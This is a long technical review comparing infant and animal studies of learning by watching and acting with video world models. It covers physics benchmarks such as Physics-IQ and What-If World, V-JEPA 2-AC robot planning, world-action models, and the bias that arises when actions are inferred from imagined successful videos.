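The two kinds of test also differ in when the child sees the outcome. In a looking test, the experimenter reveals it and the infant only has to find it odd. In a search test, the child must work out the answer before seeing it. Rachel Keen (2003), who worked on the door experiments, proposed this as one reason infants can seem to know more than toddlers. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest another, that young children may not treat some relations they can predict as ones they can use.

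For a video model, the looking test is like ranking two finished videos, and the search is like generating the right ending out of many possible ones. A model could do well at the first and badly at the second. Testing it on both tasks with the same scenes would show how large the gap is.

### What moving adds

Held and Hein (1963) ran the closest animal experiment to passive video. They raised kittens in the dark, except for about three hours a day in a striped drum. In each of ten pairs, one kitten walked around the drum, pulling a bar that carried its partner in a small basket. Both saw much the same thing, but only the walking kitten's view changed with its own steps.

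The walking kittens later put out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface, and avoided an apparent drop, while the carried kittens did neither. So seeing the scene move was not enough to learn how to guide movement by sight. But the carried kittens behaved normally after two days of moving freely in a lit room, so they could quickly acquire whatever they had lacked.

What infants learn from one way of moving may not carry over to another. Karen Adolph (1997) tested infants on adjustable slopes from the time they began to crawl until after they could walk. New crawlers went headlong down slopes that were far too steep, and an experimenter had to catch them. After many weeks of crawling, they judged slopes well, but when they began to walk, they again tried slopes that were too steep. They had seen the same slopes for months, but which ones were safe depended on what their bodies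 could currently do.

Surprise can also lead infants to choose actions that could test what surprised them. Stahl and Feigenson (2015) showed 11-month-olds a toy that seemed to pass through a wall or to hang in the air without support. Babies who saw it pass through the wall tended to bang it afterwards, and those who saw it hang in the air tended to drop it. Babies who saw either event also learned what sound the toy made more readily than babies who had seen nothing odd. V-JEPA's prediction error can also rise at surprising events, but the model cannot act on the toy to investigate them.

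### Putting a video model on the same stage

Researchers could run the plane experiment on a model that learned from video and then received a modest amount of robot data with recorded actions, none of it showing the block or the plane. The model would train on clips of the block sliding by itself and the plane spinning, and then forecast a film of a robot arm pushing the block. If it predicts a spinning plane, it has matched what toddlers could do when a hand replaced the self-moving block.

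In the harder test, the planner is given a picture of the spinning plane as its goal and chooses the arm's movements. If children's development is a good guide, many models that pass the forecasting test will fail this one, and clips of people pushing the block will help more than extra clips of the block moving alone. Causal captions should help models trained with language, as explanations helped Lampinen and colleagues' agents. Comparing them with matched neutral captions would show whether the causal words mattered.

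After a successful push, the test should continue with two versions of the stage that look identical, one where the block starts the plane and one where a hidden switch controls both. As with the two carts, film alone can't distinguish them, so the first push should be the same in both. The test should then measure whether the model changes its prediction when that push fails to start the plane.

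The kitten study suggests a second experiment. Two models would train on the same robot footage, but only one would also receive the robot's commands. The other model would then get the commands for one hour of footage, then two, and so on, until it planned as well as the first. If it caught up with only a small share of the commands, passive video would already have taught it most of what it needed, but if it needed nearly all of them, the video would have contributed little to control.

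Adolph's slope experiments suggest that a model fitted to one arm would misjudge what a longer or weaker arm can do, even in a familiar kitchen. Stahl and Feigenson's experiments with babies suggest that a robot would learn more per trial by investigating its own prediction errors than by moving at random, provided those errors are about physics. V-JEPA 2's errors often aren't, so a robot that used them to choose its trials might spend those trials on objects that merely stop suddenly.

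### Where the comparison breaks

Toddlers in the plane experiment could push the block but saw no reason to. A strictly passive model fails for a more basic reason. It has no input for a push, and no hint from an adult could change that. The toddlers' failure doesn't prove that video models must fail, because the argument for that depends on what can be identified from the data.

The children's successes are just as hard to transfer to models trained only on video. By the age of two, the children who chose the better marble object had spent thousands of hours grasping, dropping and pressing things. Watching taught them which object to use, but they already knew how to pick it up and put it on a box. Even a three-month-old who can't grasp has kicked, sucked and turned her head, and felt the results. She also has a brain and body structured by evolution, and none of these studies measures how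 much of her knowledge depends on that structure.

The kittens' problem was narrower than the robot's. They had to link what they saw to their own steps, but they didn't have to learn how heavy the objects around them were. Their quick recovery gives some hope that a little action data can connect a good visual model to a body, but it doesn't show how much action data a robot would need to learn which objects slide, tip or break.

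Children also get help from adults who have already worked out which event matters and tell them, for example by saying "the block can make it go." Video collections rarely offer this help. Captions could provide it to a model, but in Bonawitz's experiment the adult's statement was false, and it still led at least half of the toddlers to expect the plane to spin.

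## Do video generators predict correctly when the conditions change?

A video generator that shows a car braking convincingly may have learned how braking works, or it may be reproducing the many braking cars in its training videos. We can't tell which until conditions change, such as when the road turns to ice. A planner has to evaluate unfamiliar actions, so it needs a model that still predicts correctly when conditions change.

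### Balls that change speed

In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2025, first released in 2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues trained diffusion models from scratch on simulated videos of simple shapes, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. Each video showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a ball moving sideways as it fell. The models received three frames, enough to work out each ball's speed, and generated the rest. The team then compared the speeds in the generated videos with the true ones.

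The models were nearly perfect for sizes and speeds within the training range. On videos of constant-speed motion, a small model trained on 30,000 videos had an error of 0.022. A larger model trained on 3 million had an error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 error from measuring speeds in the true videos. Outside the training range, the larger model's error was 0.427, about 35 times higher. Training on more videos didn't reliably reduce the error outside the range. As a mid-sized model's training set grew a hundredfold, its error fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358.

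This failure differs from the problem of boxes with hidden weights because the first three frames show everything that matters. Still, film of fast balls doesn't strictly determine what slow balls do. Predicting slow balls from it requires assuming that the same simple law holds for both, and these models' predictions weren't consistent with that assumption.

Kang and colleagues found that when conditions changed, video generators copied the closest training example. A model trained on balls with speeds between 2.5 and 4 predicted that a slower ball would speed up. When the training videos also included mirror images, the model sometimes predicted that a slow ball moving right would reverse direction.

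Appearance largely determined which training example counted as closest. One model was trained only on red balls and blue squares. In all 1,400 tests, it turned red squares into balls and blue balls into squares. Across such comparisons, the models prioritised colour most, followed by size, speed and shape. That order is poor for a robot because colour rarely affects how an object moves.

The models did better with new combinations of familiar things. In another simulator, each video showed four objects, chosen from eight types, falling and colliding. There were 70 possible sets of four, and the team kept ten for testing. When training covered only six sets, people judged 67% of the generated videos of new sets to be physically abnormal. When it covered 60 sets, the figure was 10%, or 24% for a smaller model. The amount of training video also grew tenfold, so the improvement could be due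 to the greater variety, the extra video, or both.

The models also handled unseen collision speeds well if the training speeds surrounded them. A generator trained on internet video, which covers a vast range of events, could therefore do well by interpolating between training cases and still fail outside their range.

### Later evidence on copying

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* reports that later work also found that larger models fail to extrapolate basic mechanics. But its probes detected signals of physical laws inside video generators even when the output broke those laws, so some of the failure may arise while the model generates the frames.

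Testing released generators for copying is hard because they often fail to produce anything measurable. *PhysWeep* (September 2026) tried to get one open generator, LTX-Video, to show pendulums outside the range it treated as normal. Only one of 110 attempts gave a usable clip.

The best evidence against a fixed limit comes from puzzles. *ViDecide* (2026) trained video models on Sokoban puzzles with up to three boxes, which a player pushes onto marked squares, and tested them on puzzles with four and five. It also tested models on a path-drawing puzzle with larger boards than in training. Models that generated all the frames together solved almost none of these larger puzzles. Models that generated each frame from the earlier ones solved 32–51%, and further training that included their own generated videos raised this to 38–74%.

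Kang's models also processed all the frames together, which may partly explain why they failed. But a larger Sokoban puzzle uses the same moves as a smaller one, so solving it is more like handling a new combination of objects than predicting the motion of a ball at a new speed.

*ACWM-Phys* (2026) is more relevant to planning because its models take actions as input. They predicted well within their training range but much worse outside it, especially for soft materials and substances made of many particles. Larger models lost less accuracy outside that range, contrary to what Kang's team found. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (November 2026) found that models trained only to predict pixels reproduced physical laws "to varying degrees". Copying therefore looks like a strong tendency that design and scale can weaken, but these results don't show that they can remove it.

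### Scoring generated film against real film

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark that compares generated video with real video. The team filmed 66 experiments twice each from three angles, including a chain of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. A model receives the first three seconds of a video, or only the last frame of those three seconds, usually with a description that leaves out the result. It then generates the next five seconds.

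Three of the four measures are overlap ratios. One compares where movement happened, another compares where and when it happened, and the third compares how much happened in each place. The simplest divides the area that moves in both films by the area that moves in either. The fourth measure is the squared difference between pixels. Even two real takes of the same experiment differ a little, so the combined score is scaled to give a second real take 100%.

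The best model scored 29.5% in January 2025, and models that made more realistic video did not do better on the physics. A year later, *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) reported a score of 62.0%. It gave the generator the full three seconds, guided it with a separate world model, and kept the best of several attempts. In September 2026, *Physically Plausible Video Generation via Visual-Semantic Chain-of-Events Conditioning* (2026) raised the score of the open model Wan 2.2 from 38.3% to 44.9% by guiding it through each scene event by event.

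*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) checked the benchmark and found unclear prompts for 69 of its 198 test clips and irrelevant movement in 59. It corrected these problems and scored each clip separately. The table gives its results from June 2026 and newer ones that *PhysLoop* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) published in November.

| Model | Input | Reported | Physics-IQ Verified score |
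|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | three-second clip | November 2026 | 48.1 |
| Gemini Omni | three-second clip | November 2026 | 31.7 |
| H3 | three-second clip | November 2026 | 28.1 |
| Grok Imagine Video | one frame | June 2026 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | one frame | June 2026 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | one frame | June 2026 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | one frame | June 2026 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | one frame | June 2026 | 26.5 |
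| P-Video | one frame | June 2026 | 25.3 |

Scores from clips and from single frames aren't comparable, because one frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving. A commercial model can also change while keeping the same name. With the original prompts, Sora 2 scored 40.6 in October 2025 but 15.7 in April 2026. Better prompts raised the later score to 26.5, mostly by reducing unwanted camera movement, which has little to do with physics.

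Chen and colleagues got the highest score, 53.8, by having a language model build a physics simulation and Seedance 2.5 turn it into realistic video. Seedance alone scored only about six points lower. In a version that used a different language model and Gemini Omni as the video generator, the score was 12.1, far below the 31.7 Gemini Omni got without a simulation. A generator can apparently introduce physical errors when it redraws a correct simulation.

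These gains are only weak evidence of how well video generators predict when conditions change. A duck in a domino chain is unusual, but Physics-IQ doesn't test whether the prediction changes when the duck is removed. If the duck stands exactly halfway along the chain and the real dominoes stop falling there, a generator that ignores the duck and shows the whole chain falling gets an overlap of 0.5 for the location of movement. Since two real takes of the same scene overlap by only about 0.66 on average, the original scoring would give this video about 75% of full marks on that measure.

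### Asking for two films instead of one

*What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, May 2026) presents a test that avoids this problem. Each test case starts from a real frame just before something happens, taken from the driving collection nuScenes or from Droid, the robot recordings used to train V-JEPA 2-AC. The frame comes with one of 319 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair describe the same scene but differ in one physical detail, and neither gives the result.

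A judge first checks each film separately for whether it follows the prompt (adherence), the motion is physically possible (physics), and the rest of the scene stays stable (environment). The judge then compares the two films on the same three points and on whether their endings differ as physics predicts (outcome). The paired score is the average of these four pass rates.

One pair of prompts describes "a gentle, slow-speed crawl forward" and "a maximum-effort rapid launch forward" from the same view of a road. Suppose a generator makes the car accelerate from rest at 2 m/s² in both films. The car then travels ½ × 2 × 5² = 25 m in the first five seconds of each. Both films can look real, with the car speeding up smoothly and nothing appearing or vanishing, so someone who saw only one might well accept it as correct.

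But a crawl at 0.4 m/s² would cover 5 m, and a launch at 4 m/s² would cover 50 m. The vehicle should end up 45 m farther ahead in the launch film, yet the two films are identical. They therefore fail the paired checks on adherence, physics and outcome, and pass only the one on environment. If there were a pedestrian crossing 15 m ahead, a planner using this model could not distinguish stopping short of it from driving over it.

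The table shows pass rates in per cent. The single-film column averages the three checks on individual films.

| Model | Single film | Paired | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 69.0 | 51.7 | 45.1 |
| Veo 3.1 | 68.9 | 50.9 | 44.8 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 69.5 | 41.8 | 32.0 |
| Kling 3.0 | 62.0 | 38.6 | 21.0 |
| Cosmos-Predict2 (open) | 50.8 | 32.9 | 14.7 |
| Seedance 1.5 | 52.7 | 32.4 | 26.0 |
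| Wan 2.2 (open) | 46.1 | 28.4 | 17.2 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 (open) | 51.7 | 27.0 | 10.7 |
| CogVideoX 1.5 (open) | 34.2 | 22.7 | 11.3 |

No model scored above 52% on the paired score, and the open models averaged about 28%. Even that average overstates their ability, because a program that returned the same video twice would score 25% by passing every paired environment check and failing the other three checks. The outcome column is more informative, and the open models averaged about 13% on it.

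Cai and colleagues emphasise pairs in which both videos look right but don't differ as they should. HunyuanVideo 1.5, for example, passed 64.4% of physics checks on single videos and 12.2% on pairs. Across all nine models, both videos passed every single-video check in only 314 of 2,871 pairs, and 8.3% of those 314 failed on outcome. Most of the failures therefore came with a visible fault in at least one video. Hidden failures are less common than the gap between single-video and pair scores suggests, but they are the ones a planner would have the most trouble detecting.

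The judge, a language model called Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with human labels 82.3% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (84.0%). *PhysWeep* found that, in its clips, a similar model's plausibility ratings did not track physical coherence. But judging which of two cars stopped sooner is probably easier than judging whether a video is plausible. Each prompt produced only one video, so an individual pair could pass or fail by luck.

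### Visible changes and subtle ones

The benchmark varies six physical factors. The last column shows how often the outcome was right, averaged over all nine models.

| What changes | Example | Correct outcome (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Force or degree | light or hard braking | 40.4 |
| Spatial alignment | a gripper closes on an object or beside it | 30.9 |
| Material or medium | a wooden block or a sponge | 23.9 |
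| Obstacles | a clear road or a traffic cone ahead | 15.5 |
| Timing | a gripper closes before or after it is in place | 15.3 |
| Surface friction | dry asphalt or ice | 14.2 |

Cai and colleagues think the models respond to visual cues more than to the underlying physical state. Changes in force tend to produce large, familiar differences in motion, and the models were right 75.4% of the time on the easiest kind of force change. Changes in friction affect a car's path more subtly. The lowest score, 7.4%, was for changes in an object's mass, which often can't be seen in the starting frame. The prompt describes the change, though, so these models receive information that film of identical closed boxes would not provide.

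Visibility can't be the whole explanation, because a traffic cone is easy to see. The obstacle group consists of 15 pairs about mass and 15 about road layout, so its 15.5% average implies about 24% for layout. Familiarity may matter more. Video of cars speeding up is common, but video of cars meeting a cone in their lane is rare, so a model that copies similar cases would have little to copy. The benchmark can't test this idea, because most of the companies don't disclose their training data.

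Even the strongest models struggled with timing, and the best got only 25.6% of outcomes right. In one type of pair, the camera car speeds up either before or after the car in front does, which should leave very different gaps between the cars. In a typical failure, the camera car accelerated in both videos, but the gaps ended up almost the same.

### The case for general visual reasoning

Some researchers think video models are becoming general problem solvers. Rädsch and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Wiedemer and colleagues, *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, where "zero-shot" means without training on the task. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) credits video generators with "impressive implicit learning of physical principles" from video alone. Its example is Google's Veo 3, which can show a basketball bouncing downstairs with realistic gravity and deformation.

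That example is impressive, but the event is familiar, and the prompt already includes the ball bouncing downstairs. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises the same doubt about a falling apple. The apple may fall because the model has captured the dynamics or because the prompt described the fall.

The Decoder's *New benchmark confirms AI video generators look stunning but still can't reason* describes a broader test of reasoning in 11 models. Commercial systems led by a wide margin, but all the models had trouble with logic. *Apple-π* (July 2026) found that models did worse on scenes that combined several physical laws than on scenes with one, and worse on real scenes than on simulated ones. A model may handle a falling ball and a collision separately, but fail to carry the ball's speed over from the fall to the collision when a scene includes both.

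*What-If World* itself provides better evidence of progress on changed conditions. Seedance 1.5 got 26% of outcomes correct and Seedance 2.0 got 32%, while the two best models got about 45%. A model that returned the same video every time would score zero. Seedance 2.5 and Gemini Omni came later and may do better. The larger puzzles in *ViDecide* also differ from the training data, though not in their physics. Some of this ability does carry over to new situations, as optimists claim, but it was still unreliable on physical changes in the models tested.

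### A prompt is not a motor command

All these generators learned from captioned video, and the captions often describe what someone did. A caption such as "the driver brakes hard" is a rough record of an action, so even a perfect score on *What-If World* would not show that strictly passive video is enough.

Captions don't remove confounding either, since drivers mostly brake hard when something is in the way. The environment check should catch a generator that adds a pedestrian because the car is braking, but it would probably miss one that shows a clear road and gives the car the grip of a dry road, where most hard braking happens.

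Text prompts are also imprecise. A command to V-JEPA 2-AC specifies one exact gripper movement, while "a forceful push" could describe many. If a generator fails on such a prompt, it may be because it models pushing poorly or because it links the phrase to the wrong motion. A generator can also pass by predicting the direction of a difference correctly, even if it gets the size wrong. For example, if a real car stops in 20 m under hard braking and 60 m under gentle braking, a model that predicts 40 m and 60 m passes the test. A planner that relied on those predictions could badly misjudge a gap.

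*ACWM-Phys* found that more detailed descriptions of actions made predictions more robust outside the training range, so some of the failures with text may disappear when a model receives motor commands instead. Researchers could test this by giving a model two motor commands for the same starting frame, having a real arm carry out each several times, and comparing the predicted difference with the measured one. This test wasn't possible with the generators as used in *What-If World*, because they received only a picture and a sentence.

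## How well do robots plan with models pretrained on video?

The video generators in *What-If World* received only a picture and a sentence, and nobody used their predictions to control a robot. V-JEPA 2-AC takes exact gripper movements as input, and Assran and colleagues used it to control real robot arms. Nearly all its training data were passive video, so its results give some idea of how well a robot can plan with a model trained mostly on such video.

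### From a million hours of video to a moving arm

The first training stage used mostly YouTube videos. It used 134,000 hours of tutorials, a filtered selection from 1.6 million hours of general video, and less than 800 hours of short clips of human activity.

The second stage used four-second clips from Droid, at four frames per second, with the gripper's position for every frame. The footage totaled under 62 hours and came from about 23,000 recordings, including failed attempts. Training reduced the model's error in predicting the next frame's description from the real frames before it. It also reduced the error two steps ahead, when the model had to build on its own first prediction, as it does during planning.

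Assran and colleagues then ran the planner, without further training, in two labs that don't appear in Droid. The objects were also new, but the arms were the same type as in Droid. Each arm had a single camera, and nobody had measured the camera's position relative to the arm.

For tasks that involved picking up and placing an object, the experimenters supplied three photographs: the gripper holding the object, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The planner worked toward the first photograph for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four. The table shows success rates in per cent over 20 trials, ten in each lab. Octo, the comparison model, imitates demonstrations instead of planning. It was trained on over a million robot recordings and then on all of Droid.

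| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 |
| Move while holding a cup | 15 | 75 |
| Move while holding a box | 70 | 75 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15 | 80 |
| Pick up and place a box | 10 | 65 |

Free movement was easy for both models, but their results differed once the gripper had to touch something. To lift a cup, the arm usually slipped one finger inside and gripped the rim, so a small error meant a miss. The box allowed more grips, but the fingers had to open wide enough.

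The arm grasped the box in 5 of 20 trials when that was the whole task, yet it completed a longer task that starts with a grasp in 13 of 20. The two tests probably differed in difficulty or scoring, so these success rates are rough. Even at the higher rate, the arm failed about one time in three, which would be unacceptable if the box held glassware.

### Camera position and longer plans

A command to move the gripper 10 cm along the x axis uses an axis fixed to the robot's base. Many camera views leave out the base, so the image doesn't show which way x points. Depending on the camera's position, the same command might move the gripper left or towards the camera. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked for all their experiments. A planner could instead make one small test movement and work out the direction from how the image changes.

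Errors also accumulate in longer plans because each predicted step builds on the one before, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the arm had only ten distinct moves at each step, an 18-step job would allow 10¹⁸ sequences.

The three photographs made most of this search unnecessary, but only because a person had done part of the planning. With only the final photograph, the planner would score each step by its distance from a scene with the cup in its new place. Moving an empty gripper towards the cup may not reduce that distance.

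### How much of this came from the internet video?

Octo differs from V-JEPA 2-AC in too many ways to answer this question. Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, is a closer comparison. It had trained on 20 million hours of video, about twenty times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC, before Assran and colleagues fine-tuned it on Droid with actions. In one lab, Cosmos reached a target position 80% of the time, and both models grasped the box 20% of the time. But Cosmos never grasped the cup and never completed a pick-and-place task, while V-JEPA 2-AC completed 80% of those with the cup and 50% of those with the box.

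So more passive video didn't by itself lead to better control. The planner also tried far fewer candidates with Cosmos, which was slower, and this may explain some of the difference. Neither comparison isolates what the internet video contributed, which would require removing that video and keeping the 62 hours.

### Converting a generator

Fine-tuning Cosmos on Droid is one example of adding an action input to a pretrained video generator. Many generators produce all the frames of a clip together, so early frames can depend on later ones. But a planner needs to predict the next frame from only the past and the upcoming action. *Vid2World* (2025) retrains a diffusion generator to predict frames in order, and adds a mechanism that strengthens each action's influence on the prediction. It reports strong predictions and some benefit for decision-making, using a fairly small generator.

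The conversion needs recordings with actions, but the generator already has whatever it learned from passive video about how scenes look and move. It is still unclear how much of that knowledge is useful for control, and the best evidence comes from a different kind of system.

### Generating the video and the actions together

A world-action model generates a future video and the robot actions that go with it. Elementary probability allows two orders:

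p(video, actions | start) = p(video | start) × p(actions | video, start)

= p(actions | start) × p(video | actions, start).

In the first order, the model predicts what doing the task will look like and then infers the movements. In the second, it proposes movements and then predicts their result. The system in *OpenWAM* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) can use either order, produce the prediction and the movements at once, or keep the two separate. The order made little difference on four sets of familiar tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, where average success rates were all between 96.8% and 98.6%.

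The same system is a useful test of passive video. Yu and colleagues started from Wan2.2, an open video generator, and trained it further on 14,640 hours of video without action labels. About half of this video was synthetic, and most of it showed robots. They then added a network for actions and trained on demonstrations. The system succeeded on 97.8% of LIBERO's long tasks with the extra video stage and 68.4% without it, using the same architecture and demonstrations.

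Training on video without actions can make a fixed set of labelled demonstrations much more useful. But the extra stage also changed the generator to work forwards in time, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that change from the effect of the video. The comparison also doesn't measure the effect of the internet video in Wan2.2's original training, because both versions were trained on it.

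Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) offers encouraging evidence that pretraining video doesn't have to show robots. After fine-tuning, a version of Runway's own world-action model pretrained from scratch on web video placed objects with an average error of 16.1 cm, compared with 16.0 cm for a version pretrained on video of remotely operated robots. However, both versions needed fine-tuning, and 16 cm is a large error for a box that has to land on a mark 30 cm away.

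Runway's result is consistent with the large gain from robot video in *OpenWAM*. Runway compared two sources of video for a model with no previous video training, while *OpenWAM* added robot video to a generator already trained on a great deal of other video.

The finished Praxis-1 has 27 billion parameters. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 46.2% of 1,200 attempts on Nvidia's RoboLab-120 benchmark. The success rate was 28.0% for π0.5, a well-known robot model that turns images and instructions into actions. After Runway fine-tuned Praxis-1 on a type of robot absent from its training data, it scored 80.0% in a simulated test.

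### Better predictions before any actions

In *Video Prediction Policy 2*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of video training before adding any recorded actions. They trained Wan2.1, an earlier version of the same generator, on clips of people and robots handling objects, each covering one complete event, such as picking up a cup. They gave the models 50 photographs of robot scenes and 50 of human hands, with instructions, and had a language model judge whether the generated videos followed the instructions. The success rate rose from 4% to 90% on robot scenes and from 32% to 80% on human hands. When the clips covered a fixed length of time instead of a whole event, the rates were only 42% and 48%.

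This is a large gain without motor commands, but the data isn't strictly passive. The captions describe which hand or gripper moves, how it moves and which object it handles, so they are rough records of actions.

A second stage shortened the generation to a single step, and a third added a network for actions. The finished system takes about 0.22 seconds to choose two seconds of movement, while V-JEPA 2-AC takes 16 seconds per action. On a real two-armed robot of a type included in its training, the system succeeded in 58.5% of attempts across ten kinds of task it had not practised. After training on the same recordings of that robot type, π0.5 succeeded in 40.0% of attempts and Fast-WAM, another world-action model built on a video generator, in 20.5%.

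Starting from a video generator does not guarantee good control. Fast-WAM succeeded 97.6% of the time on familiar LIBERO tasks, but only 9.4% of the time when the tasks recombined familiar objects, layouts and goals. Guo and colleagues' system fell from 98.8% to 63.9%. Their system differed from Fast-WAM in video data, captions and order of training, so any of these may have helped.

Two other studies change less at a time. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) keeps the demonstrations and the number of training updates fixed and varies only the video training. Training the model to predict from many noise levels improved later control a lot, while training it only at the level used on the robot didn't. The gain also disappeared when the trained weights only initialized the action network, so it depended on running the improved video model alongside that network. *CSWAM* (Xu, 2026) adds a module based on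 V-JEPA 2.1 to Fast-WAM's design. Average success on two real-robot tasks under changed conditions rose from 27.5% to 70.0%, but the module also gave the system access to past frames, which may explain part of the gain.

### Plausible videos that a robot can't follow

A world-action model can fail because it generates the wrong video or because it infers the wrong actions from that video. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?* They trained an inverse dynamics model on 9,637 hours of robot images paired with actions, then froze it. They gave it either recorded or generated videos of tasks that were not in its training data, and carried out the inferred actions in simulation.

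The table shows success rates in per cent on LIBERO and on the harder half of RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots.

| Source of the actions | LIBERO | RoboTwin, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions, replayed | 72.3 | 70.0 |
| Inferred from recorded video | 57.0 | 60.7 |
| Inferred from WAN2.2's video | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Inferred from Cosmos's video | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| WAN2.2 with an added training loss | 47.0 | 40.4 |
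| Cosmos with an added training loss | 51.7 | 36.4 |

The inverse model did well with recorded video, so the generated videos were the problem. With 50 attempts per generator at a LIBERO task, at least one attempt succeeded in only about 5% of cases. Many videos looked like plausible manipulation, but the gripper was flat, its fingers bent in impossible ways, or objects appeared that weren't in the scene. The generators had used much of their capacity on the background. Zhao and colleagues also cite a persistent gap on the WorldArena benchmark between how good a generated video looks and how useful it is to a robot.

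The added loss in the last two rows punishes errors that would mislead the inverse model. Let f(o, o′) be the inverse model's output for a present frame o and a real future frame o′, let ô′ be the generated future frame, and let v be the output that the true action should give. The loss is

E‖f(o, ô′) − f(o, o′)‖² + E‖f(o, ô′) − v‖².

Training the generator against the frozen inverse model f, on tasks kept separate from the test tasks, raised success from near zero to 47%. The inverse model alone did not produce this gain. The training heavily penalizes a gripper two centimetres out of place, but barely penalizes a wrong shadow on the wall, which hardly changes f's output.

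The method relies heavily on labelled data. The inverse model learned from recorded actions, and the second term of the loss also uses them. Zhao and colleagues applied the loss to a world-action model called LingBot-VA. Its success rate under changed conditions on LIBERO rose from 35.1% to 36.7% with only the first term, 45.5% with only the second, and 47.2% with both. On the hard RoboTwin tasks, the two terms contributed about equally.

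The amount of labelled data also mattered. An inverse model trained on 500 hours of it led to success on only 1.7% of LIBERO tasks, even from recorded video. As a teacher for LingBot-VA, an inverse model became better than no teacher somewhere between 3,500 and 5,000 hours of labelled data.

The 62 hours that were enough for V-JEPA 2-AC don't contradict those figures, because its task was narrower. It had to predict the effects of movements for one type of arm, with a camera position that the team had picked by hand, while Zhao and colleagues wanted an inverse model that works across tasks and environments. Their model describes movement as the camera sees it, and a separate calculation uses the camera's known position to convert this into robot coordinates. A version that predicted robot coordinates directly never succeeded on unseen tasks without extra examples. The ambiguity about direction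 that affected V-JEPA 2-AC therefore also appears when a model infers actions from video. All the results in this study come from simulation, and the method fails when the gripper is out of view for long.

### Learning from actions nobody would choose

Yu and colleagues changed which actions the inverse model learned from. Demonstrations show only what a competent operator did in each situation, so the researchers returned to states from the demonstrations in a simulator and tried other movements, many of which did not complete the task. The inverse model received only the current frame, the robot's position and the future video, without the instruction or earlier frames.

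They then froze it and paired it with video predictors tuned to four new tasks. It succeeded 21.5% of the time when trained on demonstrations alone, with no successes on two of the tasks, and 84.0% of the time when trained on a mixture of demonstrations and alternative movements. Training on the alternative movements alone worked just as well (84.5%), so the improvement came from the variety of actions rather than the skill behind them. This agrees with the theory of Zhang, Guan and colleagues, in which expert behaviour without random variation isn't enough to learn what other actions would do.

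An inverse model that also received the instruction and the history improved only from 44.5% to 47.0% with the extra movements. It may use the instruction and history to learn which actions usually belong to a task, instead of inferring the movement from the video.

The alternative movements also improved forward prediction. Yu and colleagues gave a model a starting state and one of 16 action sequences, then checked whether its prediction was closer to the real outcome of that sequence than to the other 15 outcomes. Accuracy was 21.1% with demonstrations and 71.3% with the alternatives, compared with 6% for guessing. A planner that compares 16 candidates needs this ability, which the model trained on demonstrations mostly lacked.

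This evidence has two limits. The video predictors came from models that had trained on the new tasks, so those tasks were not new to the system as a whole. Also, trying many movements from the same exact state requires a simulator.

### When a successful film shows a lucky action

Imagining success first and inferring the actions afterwards has a flaw that better video doesn't fix. Suppose there are two ways to get a box to its mark. A shove sends it sliding across the table, and it stops in the right place half the time. A slow push, with the hand on the box all the way, works 90% of the time. People are impatient and shove 90% of the time. Nothing hidden affects their choice, so there is no confounder. In 1,000 films, the counts are:

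| The film shows | Films | Box ends on the mark |
|---|---|---|
| a shove | 900 | 450 |
| a slow push | 100 | 90 |

Of the 540 successful films, 450 (83%) show a shove. A model that has learned these films perfectly will therefore generate a shove five times out of six when it has to produce a film that ends with the box on its mark. The inverse model will correctly infer a shove, and the arm will carry it out, but the shove will fail half the time. Overall, the arm succeeds (0.83 × 0.5) + (0.17 × 0.9) = 57% of the time. Copying people without regard to success would work 54% of the time, and always pushing slowly would work 90% of the time.

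Bayes' rule shows where the error comes from:

p(action | success) = p(success | action) × p(action) / p(success).

A planner should rank actions by p(success | action), which in this example equals p(success | do(action)). A planner that imagines success first instead ranks them by p(action | success), which is proportional to p(success | action) multiplied by p(action), how often people take that action.

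The flaw can affect any system that generates a video of success and then infers the actions from it. This includes Guo and colleagues' system, *OpenWAM* when it generates video first, and the generators that Zhao and colleagues tested. An instruction such as "put the box on the mark" usually accompanies videos in which the box gets there, so a model that generates video from the instruction is in effect assuming success. Generating video and actions together has the same problem because the probabilities are the same. Zhao and colleagues' added loss doesn't fix the problem either, because it favors videos that match recorded ones, which mostly show shoves.

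A system that generates an action first and simply carries it out is imitating. To avoid this, it can generate several actions, predict the possible results of each, and choose the one that succeeds most often. V-JEPA 2-AC proposes actions before predicting their results, and it samples them at random, so its candidates don't depend on what people usually do. But it makes only one prediction for each action, so it can't represent a 50% chance of success. An action-conditioned video generator could, if the planner sampled many videos for each action and counted the successes.

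If the films include failures, another simple correction is to divide each action's share of the successful films by its share of all the films. The shove gets 83/90, or 0.92, and the slow push gets 17/10, or 1.7, so the slow push correctly ranks higher. This works only if no confounder links the choice of action to the outcome.

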